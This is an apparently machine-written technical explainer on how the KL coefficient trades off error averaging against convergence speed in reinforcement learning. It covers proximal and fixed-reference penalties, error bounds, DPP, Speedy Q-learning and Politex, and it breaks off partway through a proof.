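# Choosing the KL coefficient: averaging out errors versus converging quickly

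## What the KL coefficient controls

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule, or policy, by trying actions, scoring the results and adjusting the policy towards actions that scored well. The scores come from limited samples, so each adjustment relies on a noisy estimate, and whoever runs the training has to decide how far one estimate should move the policy. Many methods limit this movement by choosing the new policy to maximize estimated reward minus a penalty for differing from the previous policy. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, multiplied by a number called the KL coefficient.

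### Policies and values

Suppose a program has to choose among three actions, A, B and C. Its policy gives each action a probability, say one third each. After the choice, the program receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation, or state, where it chooses again. An action with a high immediate reward can lead to bad states later, so methods rank actions by value instead. The value function q_π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count, which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

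Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$$

Equal thirds have an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10, the highest possible with three actions. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, and certainty has none. The KL divergence compares two policies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the policies. For a move from equal thirds to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), it is 0.46 with the new policy first and 0.51 with the old policy first. In the usual form, which puts the new policy first, the divergence is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an action that had probability zero under the old one. A KL-penalised update can therefore make a rare action common, but it cannot introduce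 an action that the old policy never takes.

### The loop and its errors

Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, studied the penalty inside a simple scheme, approximate value iteration. The scheme starts from some estimate of the values and alternates between two steps. The improvement step takes the current estimate q_k and, in each state, puts all the probability on the action with the highest estimated value, which gives the policy π_{k+1}. The evaluation step then computes a new estimate for every state and action: the immediate reward, plus γ times the average value that q_k assigns to the next state under the new policy. In practice this calculation is never exact, so an error comes in on each pass:

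$$q_{k+1} = r + \gamma P\langle \pi_{k+1}, q_k\rangle + \varepsilon_{k+1}$$

Here P averages over the possible next states, and the angle brackets average over actions. The estimation error ε_k is the gap between the estimate that update k uses and the one an exact calculation from the same starting point would give. DQN, which stores the values in a neural network, is one example. Its ε_k comes from the network's imperfect fit.

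The improvement step makes these errors harmful. Suppose the exact values of actions A, B and C are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and one noisy pass estimates them as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. B is the best action, but this step makes the policy choose A with probability 1. On the next pass the noise may favor B, and the policy would jump back.

Whether averaging over more errors helps depends on the kind of error. Some errors average to zero because, whatever happened before, the next one is as likely to push a value up as down by the same amount. If such errors are independent and of similar size, the average of a hundred of them is typically a tenth as large as a single one. Other errors persist no matter how many are averaged. In language-model training, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that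 a policy may exploit that model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates long answers by 0.3, the average of a hundred of its scores for long answers is also 0.3 too high.

### The penalised update

Vieillard and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing improvement step with a compromise. In each state the new policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q_k(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \;+\; \tau H(\pi)$$

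The first term is the estimated value. The second is the proximal penalty, which discourages moving away from the most recent policy, and λ is the proximal coefficient. The third is an optional entropy bonus of strength τ, which favors policies that spread probability across actions. Setting both λ and τ to zero gives the original improvement step. Vieillard and colleagues also include the penalty and the bonus in the evaluation step, so that the value estimates account for them, but several well-known algorithms with a proximal penalty do not.

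With τ at zero the maximiser has a simple form. Multiply each old probability by exp(q_k(a)/λ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Starting from equal thirds and the noisy estimates 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the result for three settings of λ is:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 33.4% | 32.1% |

With a coefficient of 0.1, a single estimate shifts the policy almost entirely to the wrong action, whereas with a coefficient of 10 it barely changes the policy. The policy can then still easily shift to B if later estimates favour it.

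Only the ratio q/λ enters the formula, so the effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by ten, λ must also be multiplied by ten to keep the updates the same. A coefficient copied from one training run to another is therefore of little use unless the two runs have rewards on a similar scale.

Each new policy starts from the old one, so it retains the effect of earlier estimates. With a larger KL coefficient λ, more estimates accumulate before the policy concentrates on one action, so random errors are more likely to cancel. But the policy also needs more updates to reach a good action, and if the run stops too soon, it won't have reached the best action.

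Repeating this kind of update is called policy mirror descent. Papers on it usually express the penalty's strength as a step size, η = 1/λ, so a large η means a weak penalty.

### Two penalties under one name

In work on language models, "the KL penalty" often refers instead to a fixed-reference penalty, which penalizes moving away from one policy that never changes, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes this reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, from the "old policy", which the trainer refreshes during the run.

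The KL coefficient affects where training ends up under a fixed-reference penalty, but only how long it takes to get there under a proximal penalty, at least when the values are exact. For example, with the exact values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, a starting policy of equal thirds and a coefficient of 1, the optimal policy under a fixed-reference penalty towards the starting policy gives B a probability of 40%, and further training does not change that. Under a proximal penalty, B reaches 73% after ten updates and 99% after fifty.

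A fixed-reference penalty is often meant to keep the final model close to the reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) lists the problems this penalty is supposed to limit: drift away from normal language, over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, and forgetting of earlier abilities. Over-optimisation comes from persistent errors in the reward. A proximal penalty offers no lasting protection against it, because many small steps can still lead to an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

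An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose fixed reference is the uniform policy. With three actions, H(π) = ln 3 − KL(π ‖ u), where u gives each action probability 1/3, so rewarding entropy penalises divergence from u. The same symbol, τ, can therefore denote the second coefficient in both cases.

The literature does not distinguish the two roles very well. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses one symbol, π_ref, for the previous policy, the initial fine-tuned model or some other prior. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "the reference policy" both when explaining limits on update size and when adding a separate KL penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the fixed-reference term a "trust-region penalty", although in older usage a trust region is a neighbourhood of the current policy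 and moves with it.

Clipping can make it even less clear which penalty a "KL coefficient" refers to. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which became one of the standard methods for language models. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes two variants. PPO-Penalty penalizes KL divergence from the old policy and adjusts the coefficient automatically during training. PPO-Clip has no KL term, and instead removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a set range. Language-model runs often combine PPO with a separate penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. If the variant is PPO-Clip, the "KL coefficient" in the write-up refers only to that separate penalty, and the clipping range sets the limit on change from the old policy.

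A clipping range does not convert neatly into a value of λ either. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two changes in the probability of a word fragment. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 is a hundredfold increase but hardly alters the policy, whereas a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a modest change in ratio but moves 19 percentage points of probability.

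### A language model's answer as one action

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, which looks like a long chain of decisions. Much of the theory treats it as a single decision. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, both use this set-up. The prompt x is the state, the complete answer y is the action, and the reward r(x, y) arrives once the answer is finished. Nothing follows, so there are no future values to estimate. The value of an answer is simply its reward, and the discount and the horizon drop out. What remains is the multiplication rule from before, applied to whole answers:

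$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

Estimation errors remain even though the future values drop out. An automatic checker may score each sampled answer without error, but training samples only a tiny fraction of the possible answers to a prompt. The rescaling step needs the average of exp(r/λ) over all possible answers, and Xu and colleagues point out that a trainer has to estimate it from those few samples. A trainer also cannot set each answer's probability separately, because all the probabilities depend on the same network weights.

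The starting model also matters more than it did with three actions. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a language model rarely gives a token zero probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can still be tiny. Multiplying a tiny probability by exp(r/λ) leaves it tiny unless λ is very small or there are many updates.

The alternative is to treat each token as a separate action. Yao and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, with a single reward after the last token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is still far from the classical setting, because there is no discount and, with sparse rewards, trainers often estimate how good the answer was as a whole. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that without discounting, penalising the divergence token by token is equivalent to penalising it over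 the complete answer. So if one run sums the penalty over tokens and another averages it, the second needs a coefficient larger by a factor of the answer's length to have the same effect.

However, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that improving each token against the old policy's expected reward does not generally produce the policy the whole-answer rule specifies. Huang and colleagues offer the single-action picture as a model of one-shot reasoning, where one prompt receives one answer. A system that calls tools and reads their output partway through faces new states that it did not write itself, so it has to be modeled as making a sequence of decisions.

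### Translating the notation

Papers use different letters for these coefficients, and the same letter can stand for opposite roles. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* writes the fixed-reference coefficient as λ_KL and notes that many people use β. Zhang, however, uses β for a penalty anchored at the policy that collected the data, which is the previous policy or one a few updates older.

| Source | Proximal coefficient | Second coefficient | Symbol to watch |
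|---|---|---|---|
| Vieillard and colleagues | λ | τ (entropy bonus) | β = λ/(λ+τ), a weight on past estimates |
| Xu and colleagues | τ | none | λ, a normalisation constant |
| Huang and colleagues | 1/η, with the latest policy as reference | 1/η, with the base model as reference | η, which appears in both roles |
| Zhang | β | none | β, which elsewhere often marks a fixed-reference penalty |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | none | τ (fixed reference) | τ, the proximal coefficient in Xu and colleagues |

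When rewards are on the same scale, τ = 0.1 in Xu and colleagues' update and η = 10 in Huang and colleagues' proximal update are the same setting, λ = 0.1.

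## How the penalty averages past estimates

The rule that multiplies each old probability by exp(q_k/λ) follows from the penalised objective. Applying this rule repeatedly makes the policy depend on the average of all the estimates so far.

### From one update to the sum of all of them

Take a single state and leave out the entropy bonus. The new policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q_k(a) \;-\; \lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_k(a)}$$

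Now define a candidate answer, π̂, by applying the multiplication rule to the old policy:

$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_k(a)\exp(q_k(a)/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_b \pi_k(b)\exp(q_k(b)/\lambda)$$

Solving this definition for the estimate gives q_k(a) = λ ln(π̂(a)/π_k(a)) + λ ln Z. Substitute that into the objective, and the terms in π_k cancel. What remains is

$$\lambda \ln Z \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

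Z does not depend on the new policy, so the maximum is at π̂, where the divergence is zero. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (Azar, Gómez and Kappen, 2010) gives the same closed form for a penalty towards any baseline policy.

The algebra also shows that the value at the maximum is λ ln Z. This is a soft version of the highest estimate, close to the highest q_k when λ is small and to the old policy's average q_k when λ is large. When Vieillard and colleagues include the penalty in the evaluation step, they use λ ln Z as the value of the next state.

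The old policy came from the same rule, so it can be expanded in turn:

$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\pi_k\,e^{q_k/\lambda}\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}\,e^{(q_{k-1}+q_k)/\lambda}\;\propto\;\cdots\;\propto\;\pi_0\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{j=0}^{k}q_j\Big)$$

If the starting policy π_0 is uniform, the resulting policy is a softmax of the summed estimates divided by λ, which exponentiates each action's score and then rescales. Otherwise, π_0 remains as a fixed factor while the sum keeps growing. An action that starts with a thousandth of another's probability needs a lead of λ ln 1000, about 6.9λ, in summed estimates before the two are equally likely.

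The sum can also be written as an average. Let h_k be the plain average of q_0 to q_k. The policy above is then the one that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,h_k(a) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{k+1}\,H(\pi)$$

This form does not include the previous policy. A program could discard π_k, keep the running average and solve a new optimisation problem at each iteration, with an entropy bonus that shrinks as the average covers more estimates. Convex optimisation has a similar method called dual averaging. Vieillard and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that the penalised and averaging updates are equivalent for every λ above zero if the initial policy is uniform.

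Mathematically, the equivalence holds for any positive λ, however small, but not for λ = 0. The old policy enters each update through the term λ ln π_k, which equals the sum of the past estimates plus a constant when λ is positive. At λ = 0 that term disappears, so the penalised update picks the action with the highest latest estimate, as in ordinary value iteration, whereas the averaging update picks the action with the highest average. On a computer, a tiny λ soon makes some probabilities so low that they round to zero, which erases the record of past estimates unless the program stores the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

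### Equal weights at any coefficient

Every past estimate enters the sum with the same factor, 1/λ. After t updates each one makes up 1/t of the average, and a different λ would not change that share. It is tempting to think of a large λ as a long memory, but with the proximal penalty alone the memory is unlimited at every setting. (If λ changes during training, each estimate's weight is proportional to 1/λ at the time, as Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021) show in *Geometric Value Iteration*.)

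What λ does change is how strongly the policy responds to the average. Take two actions, A and B, that start out equally likely. After t updates,

$$\ln\frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)} = \frac{t}{\lambda}\times(\text{average estimated lead of A over B})$$

Call t/λ the sharpness, S. Reaching a given sharpness takes t = λS updates. With ten times the coefficient, the policy needs ten times as many updates to become equally sharp, and by then ten times as many estimates have entered the average. If the estimates are rewards with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in the average is

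$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\lambda S}}$$

At equal sharpness, then, a coefficient a hundred times larger cuts the noise to a tenth and takes a hundred times as many updates.

For example, suppose A is better than B by 0.1 and each estimate of this difference has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a sharpness of 30, a noiseless average would give A a probability of 95%.

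| λ | Updates needed for S = 30 | Noise in the average lead | Chance that the policy favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.58 | 43% |
| 1 | 30 | 0.18 | 29% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.06 | 4% |

If all three runs instead continue for 300 updates and receive the same estimates, they end up with the same average and favour the same action. The run with λ = 0.1 favours that action much more strongly, and since the average is probably right by then, its policy probably earns more reward.

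So the case for a large λ depends on a sharp policy doing some harm early in training. It can do harm if the run is short, or if the policy's choices during training matter in themselves. It can also do harm because a language model learns only about the answers it samples. If three unlucky scores push a good answer's probability close to zero, the model stops sampling that answer and never gets the later scores that would have corrected the average. The calculation above leaves out this problem because it assumes that every action gets a new estimate at every update.

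### A second penalty makes old estimates fade

With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the weights are no longer equal. Collect the terms of the objective that contain ln π:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[q_k(a)+\lambda\ln\pi_k(a)\big]\;-\;(\lambda+\tau)\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

The same argument as before then gives

$$\pi_{k+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a)^{\beta}\,\exp\Big(\frac{q_k(a)}{\lambda+\tau}\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\tau}$$

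Raising probabilities to a power below one flattens them. Each update therefore shrinks the contribution of all earlier estimates by the factor β before it adds the newest one. Starting from the uniform policy and unrolling as before,

$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{h_k}{\tau}\Big),\qquad h_k=(1-\beta)\sum_{j=0}^{k}\beta^{\,k-j}q_j$$

Here h_k is a moving average of the estimates. The newest estimate has weight 1−β, the one before it has weight β(1−β), and each earlier estimate's weight shrinks by another factor of β. The divisor becomes τ because 1/(λ+τ) equals (1−β)/τ.

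This average has a memory of about 1/(1−β) updates, which equals 1 + λ/τ. With λ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, β is 0.9 and the memory is ten updates. The weights decline gradually, so an estimate ten updates older than the newest still has 35% of the newest one's weight. If the errors are independent and of equal size, the variance of h_k settles at (1−β)/(1+β) times that of a single error. Vieillard and colleagues use the simpler upper bound of 1−β for this ratio. Measured by variance, the memory is longer, because a plain average would need 1 + 2λ/τ estimates, or 19 in this case, to reduce the noise as much. By either measure, the noise stops falling once training has run longer than the memory, whereas with equal weights it would keep falling towards zero.

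Here λ does set the length of the memory, but only through its ratio to τ. The policy's final sharpness depends only on τ. If the estimates were exact and constant, the policy would settle at probabilities proportional to exp(q/τ) for any λ. Doubling both coefficients therefore makes the policy less sharp without changing the length of the memory. Lowering τ towards zero with λ fixed moves β towards one, and the weights on past estimates again approach equality.

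The derivation barely changes when the second term is a fixed-reference penalty, −τ KL(π ‖ μ), with μ as the reference. The update becomes

$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\pi_k^{\,\beta}\,\mu^{\,1-\beta}\exp\Big(\frac{q_k}{\lambda+\tau}\Big)$$

and if training starts from μ, unrolling gives

$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\mu\,\exp\Big(\frac{h_k}{\tau}\Big)$$

with the same h_k. When a language model's whole answer counts as one action, h_k is the moving average of that answer's estimated reward. If training starts from some other policy, that policy's influence shrinks by a factor β at each update, like that of an old estimate.

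When λ = 0, the fixed-reference penalty is the only penalty, β is zero, and h_k is just the latest estimate. A fixed-reference penalty therefore does no averaging by itself, however strong it is. Raising τ makes the policy react less to noise in the latest estimate, but it weakens the reaction to real differences in reward by the same proportion. The formula assumes, however, that each update solves its maximisation exactly. A trainer that takes only a few small gradient steps on each batch keeps some influence from earlier batches in the network's weights, so some averaging can happen without any proximal penalty.

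Azar and colleagues derived their algorithm by starting from a fixed baseline and repeatedly replacing it with the newly computed policy, which is a reference reset. If the reset happens at every update, the fixed-reference penalty becomes a proximal one with λ equal to the old τ, and the past estimates count equally again.

### Five noisy estimates

The table compares the four cases on a small example. Action A is better than B by 0.2, and five noisy estimates of this difference are −0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.6. Their average happens to be 0.2, though the first and last have the wrong sign. Both actions start at 50% probability, and the cells give the probability of A after each update.

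| Update | Estimated lead of A | λ = 0.1, τ = 0 | λ = 0.9, τ = 0 | λ = 0.1, τ = 0.1 | λ = 0.9, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 1.8% | 39.1% | 11.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 52.8% | 81.8% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 0.9 | >99.9% | 75.2% | 99.5% | 73.6% |
| 4 | 0.6 | >99.9% | 85.5% | 99.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | −0.6 | >99.9% | 75.2% | 45.3% | 68.4% |

Without the entropy bonus, both coefficients favor the same action at every update, because both policies depend on the same running sum (−0.4, 0.1, 1.0, 1.6, 1.0). The coefficient changes only how strongly the policy favors that action. After the first misleading estimate, A's probability falls to 1.8% with λ = 0.1. A recovers at the next update because this example provides a new estimate for A regardless of its probability. A program that learned only from the actions it took would try A about once in 55 attempts.

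With the bonus, the ranking also depends on the coefficient. At λ = 0.1, β is 0.5, so the last estimate has half the weight and the three before it have a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth. The misleading −0.6 slightly outweighs the earlier estimates combined, and the policy favours B. At λ = 0.9, the last estimate has a weight of only 0.1, and A stays ahead.

If the estimates had been exact, both settings with the bonus would have settled at 88% for A, but with noise they never settle. If the noise were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, about what these five estimates show, then in the long run the policy with λ = 0.1 would favour B after 28% of updates, and the one with λ = 0.9 after 7%. Without the bonus (τ = 0), the share of updates after which B is ahead would go to zero at either value of λ.

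### Earlier algorithms that average

Several older algorithms average in this way, and some of them have no visible KL penalty. Azar and colleagues do start from one. Their method, Dynamic Policy Programming (DPP), stores a table of action preferences Ψ and takes the policy to be a softmax of Ψ/λ. Each pass computes

$$\Psi_{k+1} = \big(\Psi_k - m(\Psi_k)\big) + r + \gamma P\,m(\Psi_k)$$

where m is a soft maximum over the actions in a state. The last two terms are an ordinary value estimate. The bracket carries over how far each action lay below the soft maximum, so the evidence against an inferior action accumulates from pass to pass. Azar and colleagues prove that, without errors and with a single best action in each state, the preference for that action converges to its true value and the others fall to minus infinity.

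Vieillard and colleagues describe DPP as almost a rewriting of their scheme with τ = 0. The version Azar and colleagues analyse differs in using the policy's average preference instead of the soft maximum. The error also enters in a different place, because DPP has to approximate Ψ itself. Vieillard and colleagues argue that this is usually harder than approximating q, since most values of Ψ tend to minus infinity.

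DPP still averages when λ goes to zero, because it carries Ψ over whatever the value of λ. Azar and colleagues ran their sampled version with λ = 0, the fastest setting according to their theory. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that moves each value slightly towards a new sampled target, on a chain of 2,500 states, a "combination lock" of 2,500 states and a 50-by-50 grid, giving all methods the same computing time. Averaged over 50 runs, the largest error in the final policy's values was 0.05, 0.20 and 0.32 for DPP, and 4.08, 18.18 and 1.46 for Q-learning with the best of three learning-rate schedules. This is good evidence that the averaging does not need a large coefficient. But the program drew new samples for every action in every state, so even a policy that became sharp too early would still get data on all actions. The experiment therefore does not show what λ =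 0 would do when the policy collects its own samples.

Q-learning also averages its targets with equal weights if its learning rate falls as 1/(k+1). That schedule did worst in the same experiments, with errors of 138, 196 and 26, so averaging alone is evidently not enough. In a problem with many steps, early targets depend on early, badly wrong estimates of later states' values, and a plain average never discards those targets.

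Azar, Munos and colleagues, in *Speedy Q-Learning*, found a way around this. Their update has no KL penalty in it. It takes a plain average too, but of different terms. Write TQ for one exact evaluation pass that starts from Q and takes the best next action. Apart from sampling error, the term added at step j is

$$j\,TQ_j-(j-1)\,TQ_{j-1}$$

When these terms are summed, each one cancels most of the term before it. After k steps almost all that remains is

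$$Q_k=\frac{1}{k}\big(TQ_0+(k-1)\,TQ_{k-1}-E_{k-1}\big)$$

where E is the sum of the sampling errors. The values in Q_k are thus nearly up to date, since they come from a pass over the latest estimate, while the errors enter as an average over the whole run.

The KL penalty produces the same cancellation. Vieillard and colleagues show that with the penalty in the evaluation step, each new q equals, up to its error, (k+1) times one pass over the current average minus k times one pass over the previous average, with a shrinking entropy bonus inside each pass. Their averaging scheme becomes Speedy Q-learning as λ goes to zero. The cancellation also explains why they put the penalty in the evaluation step as well as the policy update. None of this arises in the single-answer picture of language models, because an old score is as relevant as a new one.

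Conservative Value Iteration adds the fading. Tadashi Kozuno, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya first combined value iteration, DPP and an older method called advantage learning in a preprint, *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (2017). They extended the idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Efficiency and Robustness of Softmax and Gap-Increasing Operators* (2019). In Vieillard and colleagues' notation, the resulting update is DPP's with the carried-over bracket multiplied by β:

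$$\Psi_{k+1} = \beta\big(\Psi_k - m(\Psi_k)\big) + r + \gamma P\,m(\Psi_k)$$

At β = 1 this is DPP, and at β = 0 nothing carries over and only the entropy bonus remains. For β between 0 and 1, it is the scheme with both λ and τ, written in different variables. Advantage learning is the limit as both coefficients go to zero with β fixed. Kozuno and colleagues found that algorithms that carry the bracketed term over and use a hard maximum resist random errors but not other kinds. Algorithms that only use a soft maximum were less sensitive to every kind of error, though they could end up with a poor final policy. So a soft maximum may still be worth using when the errors don't cancel.

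Politex, by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2019), came from a different field, the theory of prediction with expert advice. It evaluates each policy in full, then sets the next policy to a softmax of the sum of all value estimates so far. Politex was designed for average reward per step, but Vieillard and colleagues show that, with discounted rewards, it is equivalent to using the proximal penalty with τ = 0 and leaving the penalty out of the evaluation.

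As defined, Politex needs every past value function. A table can hold their running sum, but the sum of several neural networks is not generally a network of the same size, so a program has to store each network or approximate the sum. According to *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025), the Politex experiments kept only the last ten value functions, weighted equally, whatever the coefficient.

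Davey and colleagues studied such windows for the scheme with both λ and τ, where dropping old estimates changes the average less because their weights have already shrunk. Their algorithm keeps the last M value functions and scales up the weights so that they still sum to 1/τ. With β = 0.9, estimates more than 50 updates old have about 0.5% of the total weight in the full average, so a window of that length gives almost the same average. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, a larger M improved performance up to a point, after which the results were close to those from keeping every value function.

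## The error bound with the proximal penalty alone

Averaging makes the estimates less noisy, but this only matters if the resulting policy earns more reward. Vieillard and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the policy can lose when the scheme has a proximal penalty, no entropy bonus, and the penalty included in the evaluation step. Write q_* for the values under the best policy and q_{π_k} for the values under the policy after k updates. The norm ‖·‖ is the largest absolute entry over all states and actions. Their Theorem 1 then gives

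$$\|q_*-q_{\pi_k}\| \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j\Big\| \;+\; \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{r_{\max}+\lambda\ln|A|}{(1-\gamma)\,k}$$

Here r_max is the largest absolute reward and |A| is the number of actions. The left side is the most a program can lose, from any state and first action, by following π_k instead of the best policy.

The first term on the right is the error term. For each state and action, it adds up the errors with their signs and divides by k, and only then takes the largest entry, so positive and negative errors can cancel. If the expected error at each update is zero whatever happened before, the average tends to zero and the policy converges to the best one. (Neural networks may not meet this condition. As Davey and colleagues point out, successive estimates often share a network and much of their data, so their errors are correlated.)

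The second term, the start-up term, remains even if every estimate is exact. It comes from the arbitrary first estimate and the uniform first policy, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The coefficient λ appears only in this term, multiplied by ln|A|, the entropy of the uniform policy.

### Ordinary value iteration

Without the penalty, the usual bound for approximate value iteration is

$$\|q_*-q_{\pi_k}\| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big((1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\|\varepsilon_j\|\Big) \;+\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^k\,\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

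This bound adds up the sizes of the errors, so the errors cannot cancel. The large bracket is a weighted average of these sizes, with more weight on recent errors, and the factor in front of it contains the square of the horizon. The start-up term, however, shrinks like γ^k, which is eventually much faster than 1/k.

The weighting also affects how long a single mistake matters. Take γ = 0.9 and suppose that one update out of a hundred has an error of size 1, while the others are exact. For ordinary value iteration, the error adds 18 to the bound if it occurs at the last update, but only 0.0005 if it occurs at the first. With the penalty, it adds 0.2 in either case. The penalty thus makes the bound much less sensitive to the latest error, but old errors take longer to fade.

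For a fuller comparison, suppose there are 30 states and four actions, and r_max is 1. Values then cannot exceed 10, so a shortfall of 1 is a tenth of the largest possible value. Suppose also that each entry's error is +0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability, independently at every update.

| Method | Updates until the start-up term is at most 1 | Typical error term by then |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51 | 9.0 |
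| λ = 1 | 955 | 0.09 |
| λ = 10 | 5,946 | 0.04 |

Ordinary value iteration gets through its start-up phase about 19 times sooner than the penalised scheme with λ = 1, and if there were no errors, the penalty would only cause delay. But the error term for ordinary value iteration stays at 9 however long it runs, so the bound guarantees very little. The bound for the penalised scheme falls below 9 after about 110 updates with λ = 1 and about 670 with λ = 10.

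Vieillard and colleagues accept the slower rate as a natural result of smaller policy changes, and say that the penalty helps in other ways. They add that 1/k can be smaller than γ^k early in training when γ is close to 1. In this example, with λ close to zero, the penalised start-up term is smaller than the unpenalised one from the third update to the 23rd. But both terms are still above 15 at the 23rd update, so the advantage has no practical value.

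The reviewers also found the slower rate acceptable. One reviewer of the paper by Vieillard and colleagues mentioned the slower convergence without errors (1/k against γ^k) while listing the better horizon and error terms among the paper's strengths, and found no major weakness. The meta-reviewer at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called the linear dependence on the horizon "a significant result" and recommended an oral presentation.

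### Why the horizon is squared without the penalty

Errors can accumulate in two stages. First, each evaluation pass builds on the previous estimate, so errors of size ε can add up until the estimate is wrong by ε/(1−γ). Second, a policy based on a wrong estimate can make a slightly bad choice at every step, and these losses also add up over the horizon. Together, they give a bound of 2γε/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99, this is 19,800ε, whereas the penalised error term is at most 200ε even if no errors cancel.

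*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that a better proof could not remove the squared horizon from the bound. Its example, adapted from an earlier one for a related method, is a corridor of numbered states. In every state above the first, the program can move down one state without penalty or stay and incur a penalty, so the best policy always moves. At update k, the error is −ε for state k and +ε for state k+1, which makes staying in state k+1 look as good as moving. If the tie breaks the wrong way, the policy stays there forever, and its loss approaches 2γε/(1−γ)² as k grows. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the penalty for staying approaches 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 9, which equals the bound.

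In this example the errors cancel almost completely. Each state receives +ε at one update and −ε at the next, and after k updates only two entries of the summed error are nonzero. The average error therefore has norm ε/k. With the same errors, the penalised scheme's error term would be 1/k instead of 9. Ordinary value iteration cannot benefit from the cancellation because it uses each estimate before the next one is available.

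The squared horizon also requires errors that change between updates. If the error is the same every time, ordinary value iteration settles on a slightly wrong estimate, and its policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), which equals the penalised error term. The penalty therefore helps most when errors fluctuate and has no advantage when they are constant.

Scherrer and Lesner found another way to get a linear horizon. They leave value iteration unchanged but use more than its last policy. The program takes its first action from the latest policy, its second from the one before, and so on through the last m policies, and then starts again. With γ = 0.9, using the last ten policies reduces the factor on ε from 180 to about 28, and using all of them reduces it to 18. This method needs no KL penalty, but the program has to store the policies, and the bound still depends on the largest error, so random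 errors do not average out. According to Vieillard and colleagues, such methods have never led to practical algorithms with neural networks. They also note that the earlier bounds for Speedy Q-learning and DPP average errors but have a squared horizon, and that their own bound is the first to combine averaging with a linear horizon.

Only the error term is linear in the horizon, however. The start-up term above is quadratic in it, with (1−γ)² in the denominator. With γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, and with λ = 1 the start-up term needs about 9,550 updates to fall to a tenth of that maximum, compared with 757 for ordinary value iteration.

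### How the proof works

The proof looks at how well the running average of the estimates, h_k, agrees with itself. Exact values do not change when they go through one more evaluation pass. For any other estimate q, the pass T_π under policy π leaves a difference, called the residual, and the distance to the true values follows from it:

$$q_\pi-q=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(T_\pi q-q)$$

Here P_π is the one-step transition operator under the policy π. The inverse equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so it adds up the discounted residuals over future steps under π and can enlarge them by a factor of at most 1/(1−γ).

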